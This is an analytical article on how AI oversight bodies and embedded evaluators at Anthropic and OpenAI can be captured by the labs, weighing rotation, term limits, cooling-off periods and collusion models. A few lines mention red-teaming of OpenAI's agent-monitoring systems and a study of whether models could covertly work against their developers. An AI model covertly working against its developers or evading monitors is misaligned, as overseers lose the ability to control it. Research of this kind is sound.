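# Staff rotation, term limits and social embedding as defenses against capture of AI oversight bodies

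## AI oversight bodies, capture and the proposed defenses

AI oversight bodies are organizations that test, inspect or audit the companies building advanced artificial intelligence. Governments run some of them. Others are nonprofits, commercial firms or teams of specialists whom a company invites in. Broadly, an overseer is any person or body that does this work. The people who know enough to judge an industry have often worked in it, have friends in it, or would like a job in it later. All overseers face this problem, which bank examiners and accountants met long ago. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees at the public's expense.

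To guard against capture, older fields have rotated inspectors among companies, limited years in office, temporarily barred former officials from industry jobs, and drawn jurors by lot. A less formal idea is to find or create overseers whose friends and professional standing are outside the industry. Hardly anyone has tested these defenses on AI overseers, so most of the evidence comes from auditing, inspection, banking supervision, nuclear safety, juries and government employment. How well it applies to AI depends on how AI oversight works in practice, especially who pays the overseers and who gives them access.

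### Who oversees AI companies

Government institutes are the most visible overseers. The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test leading AI models before and after their release. Taxpayers fund the institute, which reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

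Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents, and that nobody has to act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. This may change under a clause the government proposed in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish refusal. In mid-November the committee still listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps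 in British law.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most people still use, according to NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current name and describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. It too works by voluntary agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the center has completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently supplied versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This cooperation is valuable because an outsider could not easily get such versions.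 But Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary responsible for the center, said of its powers, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Nonprofit evaluators do similar tests from outside government. One of them, METR, has staff working inside the AI company Anthropic. A small number of donors, rather than taxpayers, support much of this field. In a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a political philosopher who had worked at the US institute, described a cluster of small AI safety groups near Berkeley with formal or informal ties to a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. Nonprofit evaluators get access to a company only if it agrees. Their only real power is to publish, and the terms of access can restrict what they publish.

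Commercial auditors check a company's controls or claims, and ordinarily that company picks and pays them. They have the powers their contract grants, plus the option of refusing to sign off. Demand for them is growing. In September 2026 six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists audits among them, along with internal controls and oversight by company boards. Reviewers can also be funded in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers check the government's own classified testing of AI models, partly because their sponsoring agreements restrict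 outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money.

Red teams attack a model, for example by trying to get it to give instructions for a weapon. Their members may be employees, contractors or invited outsiders. The company usually pays them, gives them access and decides what to do with the results, which makes them formally the weakest of the overseers. They also lack common standards. Reich called the state of the practice "preposterously immature" and complained that each company invents its own procedure and labels it red teaming. Without an agreed standard for a thorough attack, outsiders will struggle to notice when a red team has gone easy on a model.

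### What counts as capture

Definitions of capture vary widely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one of the broadest, from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which counts as capture any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition would cover nearly all lobbying, including lobbying that improves a rule.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a narrower definition of capture. It requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and industry influence must have caused that outcome through an identifiable mechanism. An agency is therefore not captured if a company persuades it to adopt a sensible rule, or if it makes a bad policy without industry influence.

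A captured evaluator might soften a finding, skip a test or give a warning late. A METR researcher who plays board games with an Anthropic researcher has a tie that may be a risk, but it is capture only if it leaves the public worse protected. This is hard to prove because one would have to know what an evaluator without the tie would have concluded about the same model, and for advanced AI there is rarely a second opinion to compare. The public interest is also in dispute; the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

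Those 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, are among the few direct sources on capture in AI. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Their main fear was that rules would be too weak or would not be made at all. The older economic theory, which goes back to George Stigler in 1971, stressed the opposite danger, that established firms would welcome heavy regulation because it keeps competitors out. The sample was small and not random, and the questions were mostly about lawmakers and officials rather than evaluators, so the counts that follow are a rough guide at best.

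### Four routes

**Bargains and favors** are the crudest route to capture. An overseer gets something of value, or fears losing it, and goes easier on the company in return. Donations and gifts were described as an important channel in AI policy at the time in only four of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One academic mentioned non-monetary favors, such as speaking invitations and other boosts to reputation, that fall below the thresholds in ethics rules. Outside bodies can also fund federal staff under US law, and Stanford University paid the full cost of Reich's post at the US institute. A university is a fairly harmless source of funding, but Wei and colleagues report that companies have also paid for posts in government.

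The **hope of a future job** at a lab gives an evaluator a reason not to annoy it, even if the lab has made no offer. The movement of staff between an industry and its overseers, in either direction, is called the revolving door. One think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Another interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s: most credible experts had links to the industry, and few would refuse to join it after leaving government. In Britain, the House of Commons science committee raised concern in 2026 that Matt Clifford, who had been an AI adviser to the Prime Minister rather than an evaluator, had taken a "global lobbying role."

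**Access dependence** means that an overseer needs the company's continued goodwill to see the systems it judges. After a harsh report, the company could withhold its next model. AISI's access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then reversed its position (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Here the pressure came from a government, and there is no sign that AISI softened a finding to get its access back. Still, an institute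 that can lose access at someone else's request has a motive to stay on good terms with those who control it.

AI companies also depend on their evaluators to some extent. Reich argued that voluntary testing suits the companies because it lets them say "we are not grading our own homework" and may protect them if something goes wrong. A lab that wants these benefits has a reason to keep its evaluators, but less reason to want strict ones.

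In **cultural capture**, the overseer takes on the industry's outlook through shared identity, relationships and status, without any bargain, and may sincerely believe that the lab is right. The legal scholar James Kwak argued that this happened in US financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. In the interviews by Wei and colleagues, seven experts raised status as a channel for such capture in AI policy, for instance the standing of "builders" whose technical work supposedly entitles them to the last word on risk. No interviewee suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry.

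We can probably infer little about evaluators from that last result, because many of them come from the labs. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Similarly, in another anecdote from the interviews, a researcher at a conference on fairness in computing asked a circle of people who were sharply critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and found that a large share had.

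### The proposed defenses

Rotation reassigns an overseer to a different company after a set time. It can apply to individuals, as when an evaluator switches from one lab's systems to another's, or to whole firms, as when a company must change its auditor. A fixed term is an appointment that ends on a known date, whether or not it can be renewed. A term limit caps the total time a person may hold a post. The two are often combined, so an official might serve three-year fixed terms under a six-year limit. A cooling-off period temporarily bars former overseers from working for a company they oversaw, or from returning to oversee it.

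Two of the defenses use chance. Random assignment determines which qualified overseer inspects which company, and selection by lot, or sortition, determines who becomes an overseer, as with jurors.

Outside embedding is the social defense. The overseer's friendships, status and professional home lie in communities independent of the labs, so falling out with a lab does little harm to the things he or she values. People in AI also use "embedding" in a different sense, for putting an evaluator to work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. That evaluator may see far more than an outsider could, but also eats lunch with the lab's staff, picks up their vocabulary and hears their side of every dispute first. This second kind of embedding can therefore work against the first, even where it improves the evaluation.

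| Defense | Route it aims to block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Cultural capture through ties to one company; long-running bargains | Attachment to the industry as a whole; hope of a job |
| Fixed term | Threats of early dismissal, a form of bargain | Pressure at renewal; hope of a job as the end date nears |
| Term limit | Cultural capture that grows with years in post | Hope of a job, which it may strengthen |
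| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job at a company the person oversaw | Friendship and status; jobs elsewhere in the industry |
| Random assignment | Bargains, since neither side chooses the other | An outlook that all the available overseers share |
| Selection by lot | Bargains and job hopes among people who seek the post | Reliance on the company to explain its own systems |
| Outside embedding | Cultural capture | Bargains; hope of a job |

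None of the seven defenses does much about access dependence. A newly rotated evaluator needs the lab's permission as much as the last one did. Closing that route to capture requires a legal right of access, or a buyer or insurer who insists on the evaluation. The defenses can also undermine each other, most obviously when a term limit sends experienced people onto the job market in a field with few large employers.

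Many of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought that measures targeted at cultural capture would mostly fail. The paper lists only general remedies: recruiting people from varied backgrounds, changing the culture of agencies, and making officials aware of the risk.

### Skill and attachment

All of these proposals face the same difficulty, which is that staff build both skill and attachment during their time in post, often through the same conversations. An evaluator who talks to a lab's engineers week after week learns where its safety testing is weak, but also becomes friends with them.

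Expertise is already scarce. AISI pays less than the private sector, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff "its most critical asset." Any rule that shortens service or closes off later careers will deter some good candidates. Wei and colleagues warn that limits on movement between government and industry must leave government with enough technical talent.

How long an overseer should stay depends on how quickly they gain expertise and how quickly they become attached to the lab. If an evaluator learns most of what there is to know about a lab in the first year but attachment keeps building for five, frequent rotation prevents much of the attachment with little loss of expertise. Rotation works badly if friendships form within months and competence takes years, because it removes skilled people without preventing most of the attachment. A lab's models and methods also change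 so fast that some of what an evaluator learned two years ago is no longer useful, so rotation loses less expertise than it otherwise would. Nobody has yet measured either rate for AI evaluators.

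## What disclosures show about ties between AI evaluators and labs

In 2026, however, evaluators and labs disclosed friendships, free use of models, a job offer, and the terms on which a company may black out parts of a report. These disclosures show where attachment could form, and most of them concern METR's work at Anthropic.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and named METR as an example. The access had begun by October 15, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it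 can require them to remove predefined kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as each kind. The company compares the six to resident bank examiners, though METR is there with Anthropic's permission rather than under state authority.

By then, METR had spent two months on a narrower project, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR got deep access, more than it had expected. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models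 itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could disclose that a redaction had happened and whether a conclusion depended on it. They also listed what they had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work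 harder to check. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Because the evidence has been removed, readers have to decide whether to trust METR's people, so METR's disclosures about them matter more than they would in an ordinary scientific paper.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. It received free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, and used them mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs, but that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering.

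METR disclosed in an earlier report that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff.

One member of the assessment team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Critics usually have to infer hope of a future job from a later move, so it is unusual to see it documented during the evaluation itself, along with how the evaluator handled it.

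METR also disclosed facts that bear on its dependence on companies for access. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Until recently, the terms were even weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report on the risks of its own models. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

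METR's relationship with Anthropic has also lasted longer than eleven weeks. METR's *Updates* lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026, including reviews of risk reports, a test of a new model before release and an attack on the company's internal monitoring. METR was already interviewing key Anthropic employees and reading internal documents for the 2025 review.

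### Accenture, and the four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic's other large arrangement is a commercial one with the consulting firm Accenture, which will station evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test their alignment and safeguards. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a business relationship to protect as well as a fee. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

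OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. On November 16 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them access to some of the resources that its own researchers use. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

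Apollo has disclosed the most. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and no log shows it, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined. The rule limits what embedded evaluators can use from casual conversations, but not how those conversations may influence their outlook.

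METR intends to do two assessments at OpenAI. In one, it will look for misbehavior during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run. The other, which the two sides have only preliminarily agreed on, would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR has tested those systems once before, when one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking them and found several new weaknesses.

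Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Transluce, the remaining assessor, is a nonprofit research lab.

None of these arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to include a rotation rule, a term limit or a cooling-off period. Apollo's four-month project comes closest because it has an end date. But the limit applies to the project, and as far as is publicly known, the same six people could return for another assessment or take jobs at OpenAI afterwards. Accenture's five years, by contrast, would be a long stay at a single lab.

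### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has tried to define what independence should mean. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories set out five conditions for embedded evaluation:

- Labs should use evaluators that no frontier lab owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. Evaluators should keep editorial control and should disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
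- Labs should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions should be time-limited and serve only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property and public safety.
- Labs should not retaliate over an unflattering conclusion, in court or through funding.
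- Evaluators should have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one talks with staff.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition, since its use of Claude Code is the kind of other business the signatories wanted to exclude. METR meets the conditions on ownership and payment. OpenAI's partial access does not meet the last condition, and Apollo's rule about conversations fits that condition awkwardly at best.

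The five conditions do not limit how long an evaluator may keep working with one lab or how soon they may take a job there. Friendships and future jobs are covered only by the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. The signatories say the list is not comprehensive. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. Some of the people these rules would bind therefore helped promote them. Professions often begin this way, but people in that position have little reason to propose a rule that would prevent them from taking their own next job.

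The letter gives a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice, and cites its early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. AEF-1 bars the company from exercising organizational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings. One item on its closing checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

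### Two critics

In late 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two attacks on the forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces money and staff through the forum's members. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and people move freely among all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell.

In his second piece, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out two loopholes. The first is the word "simultaneously", which allows an evaluator who left the lab last month or who has an offer from it. Scientific journals usually look back further. *PNAS*, for instance, treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months. The second is that the ban on control covers only the company under evaluation, so a rival lab could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator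 disclosed the rival's shareholding. His example is Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025, though he does not claim that Anthropic controls it.

Bak-Coleman's most telling case is the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. METR accurately answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman does not mention that the evaluator declined the offer or that a colleague reviewed the work. METR disclosed all of this in the same report, although the checklist item did not require it, probably because of its own conflict-of-interest policy. In that policy, METR tells staff to write down each potential conflict in full and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. METR also commits to mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing those that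 remain.

That test is better than the checklist because it can cover friends, job offers and anything else that would bother a reader. But METR applies it to itself, and a less scrupulous evaluator could give the same accurate "No" and disclose nothing more. Bak-Coleman's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the standard than to METR.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." The article appeared in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and makes three main arguments. The first is that METR is too close to Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to recuse itself by that standard. The second is that METR is too small to keep track of a company with thousands of employees. The third is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR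 has.

Much of what the two critics report can be compared with METR's own pages and disclosures.

| Claim | Made by | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| METR refuses cash from labs but takes valuable tokens | Gyges | METR confirms both |
| METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models | Gyges | METR's website names 27 technical staff, without saying how many do evaluations; six work inside Anthropic |
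| METR received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving funded | Gyges | METR's list of supporters names neither body, but it is openly incomplete; METR reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 |
| Anthropic can end METR's access if METR does not "play nice" | Gyges | METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could cost it access |
| Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI | Bak-Coleman | METR lists him among its technical staff |

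Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the foundation that Reich described as the hub of the Berkeley safety groups. Gyges writes that its main funders have invested in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Without proof, the grant is evidence of a small and crowded field of donors, not of a bargain.

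There is little to say in METR's defense on authority. The open letter's signatories partly agree with Gyges, since they describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, not a replacement for it. Nobody disputes the facts about friendship, only how much they matter. METR has said in general terms that some staff have strong social ties, but not whether those people worked on Anthropic. An accountancy firm would have to establish that for each person before starting an audit.

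### Staff moves at the government institutes

The UK and US institutes have no such commercial ties, but they hire from the same small group of people. Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, came from OpenAI in 2023, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind in 2024. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US institute. Christiano had once shared a house with Dario Amodei and had run OpenAI's language model alignment work until 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off.

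Elizabeth Kelly made the best-known move in the other direction. She was the first director of the US institute, from February 2024 to February 2025. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models. Later in 2025, she joined Anthropic to run its program for socially beneficial uses of AI.

Nothing suggests that Kelly was lenient with Anthropic or that Christiano favored a former housemate. Both cases also involve prominent people, whose appointments make the news. A junior evaluator who has a friend at a lab and is attracted by its salaries may be under more pressure, and no public register records where junior evaluators work next.

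### Exposure and bias

Disclosures and career histories can show that an evaluator was exposed to influence, but not that the influence changed a finding. The obvious place to look for a change is in the findings themselves, and METR has repeatedly published things its host would not have wanted to hear. After studying the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the analysis in general and to the company's reliance on a staff survey in particular.

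METR also criticized the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double, the level its safety policy treats as a dramatic acceleration. Brinsa reports that the private version was less firm, putting the central estimate just under two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, a METR employee, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).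 Writing in a personal capacity and without having seen the unredacted report, she read the assessment as showing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

This is evidence against the crudest version of the claim that METR is captured, but it is weaker if Anthropic welcomed the findings. A finding that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before is awkward for its safety team, but Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors may well have liked it. The May review is stronger evidence, because nobody benefits from a weakly argued risk report. Outsiders also can't see which criticisms METR considered and left out, or what it would have found if Anthropic had not dropped the check on computing power.

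Cultural capture is even harder to rule out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that its conclusion matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. After seeing the data and talking to staff inside the company, the evaluators moved closer to the company's view. Good evidence would have had this effect, but so would eleven weeks of conversation with people they liked. Mowshowitz already thought the acceleration was obvious, so he sees METR as catching up, and he may be right. Because most of the key evidence is redacted, readers cannot tell whether the evidence or the social contact changed the evaluators' view.

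If evaluators with different ties to a lab assessed the same system from the same evidence, and those with friends at the lab were consistently gentler, that would be a sign of bias. Under the open letter's second condition, labs would embed several organizations and let them report their disagreements, which would produce such comparisons. OpenAI now has four assessors, but Apollo, METR and Goodfire have each taken a different task, so their findings can't be compared in this way.

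## Models of collusion and laboratory tests of rotation

Economists usually model a lenient overseer as one side of a trade. The company wants a finding softened or hidden, the overseer wants something the company can provide, and the public is harmed. Such models help separate the trades that rotation would break up from those it would not affect, though they can't establish whether a particular evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI is biased. Experimenters have tested some of the predictions with people and small sums of money.

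### Supervisors who can hide evidence

Much of this work goes back to a 1986 paper by the economist Jean Tirole on collusion in organizations. His model has three parties: a principal who wants to know the truth, a supervisor who looks for it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. In AI oversight these would be the public, the evaluator and the lab. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would hurt the agent, and the agent will pay to keep it quiet. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) sum up the main lesson of the research Tirole began, which is that the principal can prevent collusion by rewarding supervisors for information that hurts the agent. The reward has to compete with the bribe, so if hiding a finding is worth $100,000 to a lab, reporting it must be worth about that much to the evaluator, minus whatever would be lost in making the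 payment secretly.

Most of these models assume that the supervisor and the agent can hold each other to their deal, as if by contract. But courts don't enforce bribes. In Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), repeated dealings sustain capture instead. The government, the agency and the interest group all last a long time, and the agency and the interest group keep their secret bargains because each expects to gain from the next one. How much they can collude depends on how patient the parties are and what they know. The government can prevent these bargains, but according to De Chiara and Schwarz it does so by committing itself to decisions that move further and further from the efficient ones. Regulation in this model therefore gets worse with age even when the government prevents collusion.

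### A repeated exchange of favors

If repetition holds a corrupt bargain together, rotation should pull it apart. A small example with made-up numbers shows when it does.

Each period, a company gives its overseer a favor worth f, such as consulting work or an invitation to a prestigious event. The overseer then goes easy on the company and bears a burden c, which covers the effort of burying a finding, the risk of exposure and guilt. A benefit next period is worth a fraction d of the same benefit today. The same pair meets again next period with probability q, and if they don't, the arrangement ends. If the overseer takes the favor but reports honestly, the company gives nothing more. Leniency is worth more to the company than the favor costs it, so the company is willing to start.

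The overseer's temptation to cheat comes right after the favor arrives. Honesty at that point saves c but forfeits the rest of the arrangement. At the start of a period, an arrangement that is still going is worth V = (f − c) + dqV to the overseer, so V = (f − c)/(1 − dq). Leniency pays as long as c is no more than dqV, and substituting for V reduces this condition to:

c ≤ d × q × f

If f = 10, c = 4 and d = 0.9, the right side is 9 for a permanent pair (q = 1), well above c, so the exchange holds. If one of three overseers is picked at random each period, q falls to one third and the right side to 3, so the exchange fails. With only two overseers, the right side would be 4.5, which is still more than 4, so the exchange would hold.

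The company can respond by offering a larger favor. The smallest favor that sustains the exchange is c/(dq), which is about 4.4 with a permanent overseer and triples to 13.3 when three overseers rotate. That increase would end many small bargains, but it would matter less where a softened finding is worth millions to the company and the overseer's salary is modest.

The example also assumes that a missed period ends the arrangement, which is doubtful in a small field where people remember each other. If the company instead resumes its favors whenever the same overseer returns, an overseer who cheats loses the favors from all those later visits, and the condition becomes c ≤ dqf/(1 − d + dq). With three overseers the right side is now 7.5, so the exchange survives. With these numbers, breaking it takes a pool of at least 14 overseers. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organizations,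 though several of them could supply more than one evaluator. A rule against returning to the same lab would therefore prevent collusion better than a rota that brings everyone back in turn.

### Jobs, reputations and beliefs

The favor example leaves out jobs after the overseer's term. Suppose that each lenient report raises the overseer's chance of a job at the company by two percentage points, and that the job is worth 100. The expected gain from each report is then 2, or 1.8 after discounting. Adding this to the right side of the original condition raises the total from 3 to 4.8 with three overseers and no memory. Leniency is worthwhile again, even though rotation has worked as intended.

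De Chiara and Schwarz model this route. The company lasts forever, but each expert inspects it once and leaves, which is the extreme case of rotation. An expert sometimes finds evidence that a product is unsafe and can hide it. Hidden bribes cannot sustain capture in this model because the next expert cannot see whether the company paid the last one. The company therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise to pay, and experts who understand this have no reason to trust it.

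A job offer works as an incentive for leniency because other people can see it. When a company hires a lenient former inspector at a good salary, the next inspector learns that leniency is rewarded, and the company has a reason to keep rewarding it. The two sides never need to discuss the arrangement. If anyone complains, the company can say, perhaps truthfully, that it hired the person for their skill.

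De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate their results with a product that is worth 20 to the company if approved. Half the time the product is unsafe and does damage of 30. The expert can hide the evidence in only one case out of five, at a cost of 0.5. By their formula, capture becomes possible once the company's discount factor reaches about 0.23, so only a very impatient company could not capture the expert. At a discount factor of 0.9, the company can credibly promise a salary premium of about 2.8, more than five times the cost of hiding the evidence.

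Bribes could also work in this model if experts could safely tell their successors whether the company had paid. Admitting to a bribe is usually risky. However, many favors in AI oversight, such as early access to a model or a place on a panel, are legal and visible enough that evaluators can see who gets them, so they probably behave more like jobs than bribes.

A blanket ban on industry jobs would stop this kind of capture, but it would waste the experts' knowledge and make the post less attractive. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban, under which only experts who reported unfavorable evidence may join the industry afterwards. Where an expert files several reports, the ban should depend on the early ones, because if only the last report counted, the company could safely try to capture the expert for all the others. They also find that a cooling-off period should vary with what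 the expert reported, and that a uniform length for many agencies is unlikely to be best.

The conditional ban would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. In the model, experts can hide evidence but cannot invent it, whereas much of an AI evaluation consists of judgments, as METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports did. An evaluator who needed a single unfavorable finding to be allowed to take a job at OpenAI could probably produce one.

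Labs can also reward evaluators for favors done to other labs. If every lab rewards evaluators who have a reputation for being reasonable, moving an evaluator from one lab to the next hardly matters, and q in the favor condition stays close to 1. Rivalry limits this, since Anthropic gains little from leniency toward OpenAI and might benefit from strictness. But the labs share an interest in evaluators who don't call for a halt to AI development, and rotation among labs offers little protection on that question.

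Cultural capture doesn't fit the favor model, because an evaluator who sincerely believes that the lab is right loses nothing personally by going easy on it. With c = 0, the condition holds for every value of q, and the company doesn't need to offer a favor.

### Why some movement and repetition may help

Rotation and job bans also have costs that a model of bribery leaves out. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two reasons why a government might want its regulators to be able to move to industry later. Regulators who build skills that the industry values may also become better at regulating, and they may regulate more aggressively to show the firm how good they are.

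Che also argues that some tolerance of collusion can help. A regulator who hopes to be paid to stay silent must first find something worth hiding, and so monitors harder. Since the deal sometimes falls through, the public gets some of the benefit of the extra monitoring. The argument is ingenious but a shaky basis for policy, because it relies on corrupt deals failing often enough.

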